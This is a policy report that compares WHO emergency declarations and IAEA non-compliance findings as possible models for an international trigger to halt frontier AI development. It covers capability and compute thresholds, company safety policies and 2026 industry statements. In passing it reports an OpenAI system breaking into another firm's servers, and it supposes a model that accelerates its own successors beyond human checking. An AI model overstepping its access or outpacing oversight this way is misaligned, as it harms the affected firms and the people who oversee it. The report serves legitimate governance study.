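# Declaring a hazard or finding a violator: two models for triggering a halt to AI development

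## What is a halt trigger, and how does declaring a hazard differ from finding a violator?

States could agree in advance to halt work on the most capable AI systems if certain conditions were met, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. Somebody would have to determine when those conditions were met, and two existing institutions show how this can work. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency, which identifies a danger without blaming anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, can find that a particular state has broken its obligations.

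Suppose a company tests a new model and discovers that it can do most AI research unaided, from choosing the experiments to writing the code and working out what to try next. The company reports the result to an international body with the power to order a halt. Declaring a hazard and finding a violator differ in what that body would be determining.

The body might be determining that a danger exists. The danger is that a model with this ability could help build a better successor, which could help build a better one still, faster than people can check the results. In that case, it hardly matters who built the model or how well they behaved. Or the body might be determining that someone broke a rule. The test result is not enough for that, because there must also be a rule, perhaps a ban on training such a model without permission, and evidence that this company broke it.

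A hazard can exist without a violation, and vice versa. A company may have created a serious danger even if it trained its model lawfully, tested it carefully and reported the result the same afternoon. Hiding the tests of a model that a company had a duty to report is a violation, even if the model is mediocre and threatens nobody.

A *halt trigger* consists of a condition and a determination that the condition is met, which together oblige developers to stop or pause specified AI work. A *hazard declaration* is an official determination that a dangerous situation exists, made without deciding whether anyone broke a rule. A *non-compliance finding* is an official determination that a named party broke an obligation it had accepted. These parties are mostly *frontier developers*, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models.

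### Thresholds

Most proposals for a trigger start from a threshold. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability chosen in advance as grounds for action, such as the ability to give useful help with biological weapons or to do AI research autonomously. A *compute threshold* is a limit on the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes different weaknesses in compute thresholds and capability thresholds. Compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. A compute limit can therefore miss a small dangerous model while making evaluators spend their time on large harmless ones, and the Forum, an industry association, thinks it works at best as a first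 filter. Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger, but they can leave out how people will use a system after its release. The Forum also considers risk thresholds, which put a number on the probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do. It regards these as hard to apply to AI for now, because AI lacks the decades of accident data that aviation regulators rely on.

In the imagined case, a compute threshold could have alerted the international body before training began, but only that a large model was coming. A capability threshold would have been based on the model's abilities, which were what mattered, but it could not have been applied until somebody had built and tested the model. Negotiators might well want both thresholds in an agreement.

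### Condition, determination and consequence

People discussing "triggers" and "red lines" often conflate the condition, the determination and the consequence. The condition is a state of the world, such as a model being able to do most AI research unaided. The determination is a decision by someone with authority that the condition holds. The consequence is what people must then do, which could be anything from postponing one product to stopping every large training run in the world.

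*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might stop together after a model fails a safety test, shows how far these can vary independently. It contains four versions of one scheme, and the condition in all of them is much the same: evaluations reveal dangerous capabilities. In the first version pausing is voluntary and only public pressure backs it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed to pause if any one of them fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. So the third version changes who makes the determination, and the fourth changes the force of the consequence. (The paper also warns that competitors who agree to stop work together may be violating antitrust law.)

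Companies already use conditions of this sort. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds but no halting conditions, and NVIDIA had the reverse. A capability threshold is therefore not always a halt trigger, and for several companies it mainly marks the point at which stronger safeguards are required.

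Even policies that provide for a halt rarely trigger it on a model's ability alone. In the policies METR reviewed, the usual condition is that the model has reached a worrying level of ability and the company lacks adequate safeguards for it. Meta, for example, committed to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI calls for safeguards before release at its "High" level, and during development as well at its "Critical" level. An international body that adopted this kind of condition would have to judge a company's safeguards as well as the model's test scores, and safeguards are much harder to judge from outside.

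Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed is the weakest part of these policies, because each company judges its own systems. In July 2026, several outside experts thought that an OpenAI system might have crossed the company's own "critical" threshold when it broke into another firm's servers, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide whether the system had crossed it.

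### The two models side by side

No published work appears to compare the WHO and IAEA procedures as models for an AI halt, so the comparison below is an inference from the general outline of how each body works.

| | Hazard declaration (WHO) | Non-compliance finding (IAEA) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A situation: an extraordinary event that may spread disease across borders | The conduct of a named state |
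| What must exist beforehand | A body with authority to declare, and criteria for doing so | An obligation that the state had already accepted, normally in a safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets the IAEA verify its nuclear material |
| Evidence and standard of proof | Outbreak reports and expert assessment of the risk; criteria, but no fixed standard of proof | Inspections, nuclear accounts and samples, measured against the state's obligations; again no fixed standard of proof |
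| Who decides | The WHO Director-General, after advice from an Emergency Committee of experts | The Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, by vote if necessary |
| Whom the consequence binds | Nobody, strictly: the Director-General issues recommendations to states | The named state, which must remedy the breach; the board also reports it to the UN Security Council |
| How it ends | The Director-General ends it when the event no longer meets the criteria | No expiry date; in practice, when the state has put matters right and the board accepts this |

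The row on consequences matters most for AI. A WHO declaration currently obliges nobody to stop anything, so it would not count as a halt trigger. A treaty that borrowed the WHO's way of determining a danger would have to add the duty to halt. The parties to an AI treaty could do this, because hazard declarations carry only advice at the WHO by its member states' choice.

A hazard declaration could also cover more companies than a finding of violation. If the company in the imagined case has a model that can do most AI research, its closest rivals will probably have one soon. A declaration about that ability could apply to all of them, while a finding against the first company would leave the others free to continue unless they had also broken the rule.

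The two also require different kinds of judgement. Finding a violator means judging what a party did and whether its obligations allowed it. Declaring a hazard is closer to forecasting, because the people doing it have to judge how bad a situation could become, often before much harm has occurred. They can reason well from the evidence and still be wrong. A mistaken finding harms one party by wrongly labelling it a violator, whereas a mistaken declaration that triggers a halt could idle a whole industry that had done nothing wrong.

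### Why a breach needs a prior obligation

Under international law, a state can breach an obligation only if the obligation bound it at the time. India is the standard example in the nuclear field. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, to widespread condemnation, but it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had not promised to forgo them. The IAEA therefore had no such promise to hold India to, however dangerous the tests were.

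A hazard declaration does not have this gap. Before declaring an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the WHO had to decide whether the outbreak met the criteria for one. Nobody had to show that Guinea, where the outbreak began, had broken a rule.

Both models need a treaty. States had to give the WHO the power to declare emergencies, and they would also have to agree to any duty to halt that follows from an AI declaration. Finding a violator further requires a rule that was already binding on the party when it acted and was specific enough for somebody to judge whether the party had complied.

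This requirement is demanding for AI because the people who draft the rule have to anticipate and describe the dangerous ability before any model has it. A compute limit suits this approach fairly well, since a developer knows how much compute it is about to use and can decide to use less. A limit on ability is harder to apply. A developer may learn what its model can do only by testing it after training, and many developers would consider it unfair to forbid them from building something they could not foresee. A hazard declaration could cover an ability that nobody had thought to list, but developers would know less about what might stop them.

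The company policies do not fill the gap. They are voluntary, so a company that ignored its own threshold would break a promise to the public without putting any state in breach of a treaty. An international finding of a violation would need either an obligation on states to control the companies on their territory or a new arrangement that bound the companies directly.

### Why the question is live in 2026

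Proposals to halt AI development came mainly from outside the industry until July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that Washington support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces the full text. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and by September Fortune (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 1,300.

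The statement's signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count from the day it appeared that Mowshowitz quotes, though they included chief scientists and co-founders. The statement does not yet call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with support from a third party when the time comes. The statement warns of AI research speeding up beyond human control, but it sets no threshold for when that has happened and does not specify who would decide.

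Anthropic had come closer to naming a condition in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company gave *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI systems that meaningfully accelerate their own development, as the trigger for a coordinated pause. It argued that a company pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever continued.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since distinguished more sharply between slowing AI development and stopping it. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, then common limits among democratic countries, then coordination with China. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,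 Part 2* (2026), describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Yet the legislation Amodei proposes in the same essay contains something very like a halt trigger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists among the legislation's five principles capability thresholds beyond which models could not be trained or deployed without matching gains in safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers such training pauses to limits on computing power because they reward companies for building safer technology, and that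 he suggested a federal centre could determine when a pause is warranted. The proposal therefore includes a condition, a determination and a consequence, all at the national level. Amodei seems to reject a general pause but accept a conditional one.

Anthropic has also taken voluntary steps. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the training delay, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers only to slow down slightly (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

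OpenAI has been more willing to use the word "stop". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), asked in September for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". He wrote that OpenAI's own framework already requires it to do so when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system, but conceded that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. State lawmakers had pressed the companies on this point a few days earlier, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, calling for a pacing framework that the laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify.

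As of early December 2026, no known agreement obliges any state or company to halt AI development when a stated condition is met. The nearest thing in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Its commitments are voluntary, as *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also notes. The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that a model like the one in the imagined case exists, but neither has publicly committed to halt anything in response.

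## How does the WHO declare an international health emergency, and how well has it worked?

The WHO gets its power to declare emergencies from the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 parties. Member states rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the respiratory disease SARS spread between continents in 2003. The old version covered only a short list of named diseases, which did not include SARS because it was new. The current version covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever the cause, and allows the WHO's Director-General to declare a *public health emergency of international concern*, or PHEIC.

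### How the WHO learns of an outbreak

Normally the government of the affected country reports the outbreak itself. Annex 2 of the Regulations sets four questions for its health officials to answer about any worrying event:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

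If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. Suppose several people in a border town die of a fever that local doctors do not recognise. Officials must report it because the deaths are serious and the disease is unexpected, even if they do not know whether it can spread. Notifying the WHO does not mean conceding that there is an emergency, and most notified events never become one. For smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus and any new subtype of human influenza, governments must report even a single case, whatever the answers.

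A government may prefer not to report an outbreak, because the news can reduce trade and tourism. Article 9 therefore allows the WHO to use reports from other sources, such as doctors, journalists and neighbouring states. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must ask the government to verify it, and Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the danger is large enough, the WHO should share its information with other states, but it cannot send investigators uninvited.

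Governments that report get some confidentiality in return. The WHO is generally not allowed to share their reports until it declares an emergency, confirms that the disease has spread internationally, or has evidence that local control is likely to fail.

### How the Director-General decides

A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. The disease need not have crossed a border yet, and there is no fixed threshold for cases or deaths.

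Under Article 12, a Director-General who thinks that an emergency is occurring first consults the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General then decides. The affected state can therefore argue its case but cannot veto a declaration. It also has some influence over the committee, since at least one member should be an expert it nominated.

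The Director-General must consider the information provided by the state, the Annex 2 questions, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread, and disruption to travel and trade. Article 12 does not rank these factors, so a Director-General can lawfully reject the committee's advice. Before ending an emergency, the Director-General consults the committee and the affected states again.

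### What a declaration does

After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General issues non-binding *temporary recommendations*, such as health checks at airports or isolation of patients. Under Article 15, these lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. The WHO's member states meet annually in the World Health Assembly, and the recommendations may not continue beyond the second such meeting after the declaration. The polio recommendations have nonetheless continued well past that limit. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*, the Director-General declared the polio emergency in May 2014 and was still extending the recommendations in May 2026, after the committee's 45th meeting.

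States may go further than the WHO recommends, but Article 43 sets binding conditions. Extra measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel more than available alternatives that would protect health equally well. A state that significantly disrupts international traffic must inform the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule or punish it.

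A declaration can still carry legal weight inside a country. *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) describes research on COVID-19 that found governments routinely cited the PHEIC in executive decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful and proportionate. The binding orders came from national governments, which could have declined to issue them.

### The pandemic emergency tier

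Amendments in force since September 19, 2025 added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of health systems there, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
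- it requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as an ordinary PHEIC, and the recommendations that follow are still only advice. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposed lower level, the "early action alert", for events that needed WHO recommendations but did not amount to a PHEIC. This was an odd choice, because many complaints about the system are about late alarms.

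Eleven states rejected the amendments, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. Seven of them did so only because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. It is unclear what legal effect a pandemic emergency would have on a state that has not accepted the tier. As of early December 2026, no Director-General has declared one.

### The record

Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since the 2005 Regulations took effect.

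| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 25, 2009 | August 10, 2010 | 15 months |
| International spread of polio | May 5, 2014 | Continuing | Over 12 years |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 8, 2014 | March 29, 2016 | 20 months |
| Birth defects and neurological disorders linked to Zika | February 1, 2016 | November 18, 2016 | 9 months |
| Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | July 17, 2019 | June 26, 2020 | 11 months |
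| COVID-19 | January 30, 2020 | May 5, 2023 | 39 months |
| Mpox, first emergency | July 23, 2022 | May 11, 2023 | 9 months |
| Mpox, second emergency | August 14, 2024 | September 5, 2025 | 13 months |
| Bundibugyo Ebola in the DRC and Uganda | May 17, 2026 | Continuing | Over 6 months |

Emergency Committee meetings have not always led to a declaration. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and never recommended one. The committees on yellow fever in 2016 and on a smaller Ebola outbreak in the DRC in May 2018 did not recommend one either.

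### Four disputed decisions

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak to the WHO in March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which was treating many of the patients, called the epidemic out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene an Emergency Committee until August 6, and she declared a PHEIC two days later. By then West African countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

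The Associated Press later obtained internal emails and memos showing that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June. WHO staff warned in one memo that a declaration "could be seen as a hostile act". A declaration does not formally accuse anyone, but WHO officials evidently expected the governments concerned to see it as an accusation. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, which independently reviewed the WHO's response in 2015, called the delay unjustifiable. It recommended an intermediate level of alert, similar to the one that states rejected in the recent amendments.

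The next large Ebola epidemic began in the eastern DRC in August 2018. The committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, although by June there had been more than 2,000 cases and the disease had reached Uganda. In June the committee agreed that the outbreak was a regional emergency but said it did not meet all the criteria for a PHEIC. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said a declaration would gain nothing and could do harm, since other countries might close borders or stop flights in response. The committee changed its advice on July 17, after a case in Goma, a city of well over a million people on the Rwandan border.

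Aavitsland's reasoning may have been sound as policy, but it does not fit the Regulations' definition of a PHEIC. That definition concerns the event and the response it may require, not whether announcing the emergency would do more good than harm. In effect, the committee let the expected behaviour of other governments influence its finding about the disease.

The committee first met about COVID-19 on January 22 and 23, 2020, and its members disagreed over whether the outbreak in China was already a PHEIC. Several thought it was too early, and some disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did not declare one. Over the following week, the number of confirmed cases in China rose more than tenfold, and the virus spread from person to person in several other countries. The committee met again on January 30 and almost unanimously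 advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19 in 2021, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22, 2020, eight days before the WHO declared an emergency. But the panel was more troubled by what happened after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month because so many governments waited to see how the disease would develop. An earlier declaration might not have stopped them from waiting.

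On July 23, 2022, Tedros declared a PHEIC for mpox without the support of a majority of the committee, the first time a Director-General had done so. The disease was spreading in dozens of countries where it had rarely appeared before, mostly among men who have sex with men. The committee had advised against a declaration in June, and when it met again on July 21, nine members opposed one and six supported it. Opponents pointed to the low number of deaths and the risk of stigmatising gay men. Supporters argued that cases were still rising and that there was a chance to stop the virus from establishing itself in new populations.

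Cases began falling within weeks. It is hard to know how much the declaration contributed, because many of the men at risk were already changing their behaviour and some countries had begun vaccinating. But the episode showed that the Director-General could in practice decide alone, which had not been obvious in January 2020.

### How consistent are the decisions?

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, Mullen, Potter, Gostin and colleagues (2020) examined all 66 statements that committees had issued on nine events, from the 2009 influenza pandemic to COVID-19. They recorded which of the three parts of the definition of an international emergency each statement relied on and how it explained them. They found that committees interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and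 often failed to say which ones an event had met. Their method could not show which decisions were wrong, because a committee may reach a sensible conclusion and explain it badly. Poor explanations do, however, leave outsiders with little to check a decision against.

Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from the word "extraordinary" in the WHO's definition of an emergency. The WHO declared the polio emergency when there had been fewer than a hundred cases worldwide that year, far fewer than in many outbreaks that never led to a declaration. But polio was close to eradication, and its spread into new countries threatened decades of work. A fixed case threshold would probably not have triggered a declaration.

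The WHO has also been criticized for overreacting. The 2009 influenza pandemic was mild for most people, and some European politicians accused drug companies of influencing the WHO's decisions. In 2011, an external review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of this. But the WHO had kept the names of the committee's members secret during the emergency, which made the accusation harder to rebut.

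### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

On May 17, 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC over an epidemic of Ebola disease in the DRC and Uganda. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the better-known Ebola virus and had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons, which follow the three parts of the PHEIC definition.

Ituri province in the DRC had reported only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the real outbreak was much larger and helped to make the event extraordinary. There was also a risk to other states, because two travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, within 24 hours. The countries concerned needed international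 help to find out how far the disease had spread and to contain it. Tedros made the declaration before anyone had measured the outbreak, whereas the 2014 and 2019 declarations came after well over a thousand reported cases.

He also declared the PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, which he told reporters no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). He relied on the paragraph of Article 12 under which, once the affected states agree, the committee's task is to advise on recommendations. Another paragraph of the same article lists the committee's advice among the things a Director-General must consider in deciding whether there is an emergency, so a strict lawyer might object. The objection had little practical effect, because the committee met on May 19 and agreed with him that there was a PHEIC and that it was not a pandemic emergency.

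The committee came to the same two conclusions in August. Uganda had detected no new cases since July 16, but the committee said the epidemic's growth in the DRC was of "grave concern", according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The committee met for a third time on November 17, and the next day Tedros again determined that the epidemic was a PHEIC.

He issued updated recommendations on November 25. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that they call for more intensive action in the parts of the DRC where new cases are occurring or transmission is increasing. Under the recommendations, other countries should use targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who may have been exposed, without unnecessarily disrupting flights. The committee also wanted faster clinical trials of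 vaccines and treatments, without lowering scientific or ethical standards, and better protection against infection inside health facilities, including from unsafe injections.

By December 2 the DRC had reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This is the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one. Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, short of the 95% target. In the three weeks to November 17, the WHO counted 720 deaths, 452 of them outside treatment centres. It considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Kenya and Nigeria had also recorded cases, but neither was reporting new ones by mid-November.

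The early declaration did not contain the epidemic in the DRC. It may still have helped, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and no declaration could have ended the fighting in Ituri. Tedros said in May that the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, so the declaration came late in the outbreak even though it was early compared with those of 2014 and 2019.

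### Do states follow the advice?

Governments have often imposed travel restrictions that the WHO advised against. *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2017) searched public sources for the travel rules of 196 countries and found that 58, about 30%, had exceeded or disregarded the recommendations. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had earlier reported that nearly a quarter of WHO members had imposed such measures.

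Compliance was worse during COVID-19. The committee recommended no travel or trade restrictions in January 2020, and at the end of February the WHO was still advising against restrictions on countries with outbreaks. By April 20, all 217 destinations monitored by the World Tourism Organization had introduced restrictions. This is weaker evidence of defiance than the Ebola figures, because the disease had spread to most of the world by then and the case for restrictions had changed.

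When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in 2026, the WHO told other countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, saying that such measures drive people to unmonitored crossings and hamper the response. The United States announced travel restrictions the next day, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the affected countries a day later, and Canada announced a 90-day ban on May 26, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* also names the United Arab Emirates. The full number may be higher, because this list comes from news reports and nobody appears to have published a systematic count for this epidemic.

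The temporary recommendations of May 22 repeated the advice in milder terms. WHO did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry to travellers, and it asked every state to report quarterly on how it was carrying out the recommendations (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Tedros urged states with bans to reconsider, warning that bans could discourage openness about outbreaks (Anadolu Agency, *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). The United States instead tightened its rules in July, barring its own citizens in the DRC from flying home commercially until they had spent at least 21 days in a third country.

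Even a few bans can disrupt travel beyond the states that impose them. Reuters reports that KLM cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' entry rules applied to crew who had recently been there. The European Union did follow the WHO's advice. In June the United States urged European governments to impose restrictions of their own to keep the virus from spreading during the football World Cup, but the European Commission saw no evidence that they were needed.

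Völkerrechtsblog argues that blanket travel bans are hard to reconcile with Article 43, because studies of past outbreaks have found that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease rather than prevent it, and that the effect soon fades. A government might reply that a few weeks' delay is worthwhile if it uses the time to prepare. Under Article 43, it would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as screening, would not protect its population as well. A government can ignore a recommendation without breaching the Regulations, but it does breach them if its restrictions fail to meet the conditions in Article 43.

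Compliance has been better in some respects. The WHO had recommended that affected countries consider postponing mass gatherings, and Uganda postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people. Tedros publicly thanked Uganda's president for the decision. But Uganda had its own strong interest in avoiding an outbreak among the pilgrims, so this is weak evidence about whether states will follow advice that goes against their interests.

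### Does a declaration come too late to help?

In October 2026 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published a report on mpox that criticized relying on emergency declarations at all. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, called preventable health emergencies "a sign of failure" and said that by the time an emergency is declared, the world is already acting too late for many people. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the report's launch.

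Mpox fits this argument well. The virus had caused sporadic outbreaks in poor African communities for more than 50 years before it spread widely enough to prompt the 2022 declaration. Even then, wealthy countries rolled out vaccines while the DRC, at the centre of the disease, had none. Els Torreele, who wrote the report, said that warning signs accumulated there during 2023, including rising case numbers and a new sexually transmissible variant, but that "nobody was really listening until August 2024", when the WHO declared mpox an emergency for the second time.

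Defenders of declarations usually argue that they bring money and attention that would not otherwise arrive, and the same history offers some support for this. Cullinan notes that the 2024 declaration mobilised resources against mpox. Torreele agreed that it remains important to say when an outbreak is out of control, but objected to the waste and expense of doing so late. She and Clark want governments to invest earlier in primary health care and in communities that can detect outbreaks themselves. This is a good argument for spending more before an emergency, but not a reason for the WHO to stay silent once one has begun.

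A declaration does not guarantee enough funding. In 2026 Tedros released a further $3.4 million from the WHO's emergency fund within days, bringing the total to $3.9 million. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies, according to Völkerrechtsblog. But the United States, once the WHO's largest contributor, had withdrawn its support. It had also cancelled about 80% of its development agency's global health awards, which had paid for thousands of the community health workers who watched for outbreaks. By July, field coordinators were still reporting shortfalls.

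## How does the IAEA find a state in non-compliance, and how well has it worked?

The IAEA mainly checks obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement that follows a standard IAEA text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and inspectors check for *diversion*, the agreement's term for moving that material into weapons.

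### How inspectors count nuclear material

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The state divides its nuclear facilities into areas and keeps an account for each, recording how much material came in, how much left and how much should remain. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency then calculates how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. Small gaps are normal because some uranium sticks to the equipment and measurements are never exact.

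When planning inspections, the agency judges how large a loss of nuclear material would matter by using the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kg of the isotope if it is less enriched. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, explains that these amounts allow for losses during manufacturing.

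Iran's stockpile shows how the yardstick works. The agency estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). At 60%, about 265 kg of that would be uranium-235. Dividing by the yardstick's 25 kg gives a little over ten, which is why news reports often describe the stockpile as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

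The significant quantity is a goal for inspectors, not a legal threshold. A state breaks its agreement if it hides even a few grams of plutonium, but not if it declares tonnes of uranium and lets inspectors count it. Most of the findings below concern undeclared material or obstruction of inspectors, and none simply followed from a measured loss of 8 or 25 kg.

An audit of declared material can also miss material that the state hasn't declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. In 1995 the Board of Governors reiterated that inspectors should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). Many states have since signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. But showing that a country has no hidden material is still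 much harder than checking the material it has declared.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's board. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it immediately and "shall report" the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force.

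The IAEA's inspectors supply the evidence, and the governments on its board decide whether it amounts to non-compliance. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay (2015) approves of this practice in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, the main study of these cases, arguing that it protects the staff's reputation for neutrality and makes governments take responsibility for the accusation. The board prefers to decide by consensus. If it cannot reach one, a majority of the states voting for or against is enough, so abstentions do not block a finding.

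The Statute sets no deadline for the board to report a finding to the Security Council. Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the agency's safeguards department during several of the cases below, notes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the board can make the finding, demand a remedy and report to the Council all at once or one after another. The Council can ignore a report, as it did for some years with North Korea, or it can issue a statement or pass a resolution that imposes sanctions.

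### When inspectors cannot verify

Under paragraph 19 of the standard agreement, the board may also make the same reports, including to the Security Council, if it concludes that inspectors cannot rule out diversion. This *unable-to-verify finding* requires no proof that the state broke a rule.

Paragraph 19 lets the board act when inspectors cannot tell whether nuclear material has been diverted. Suppose a state bars inspectors from a plant that held 50 kg of highly enriched uranium. The inspectors cannot show that the uranium went into a weapon. If the board could act only on proof of diversion, the state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

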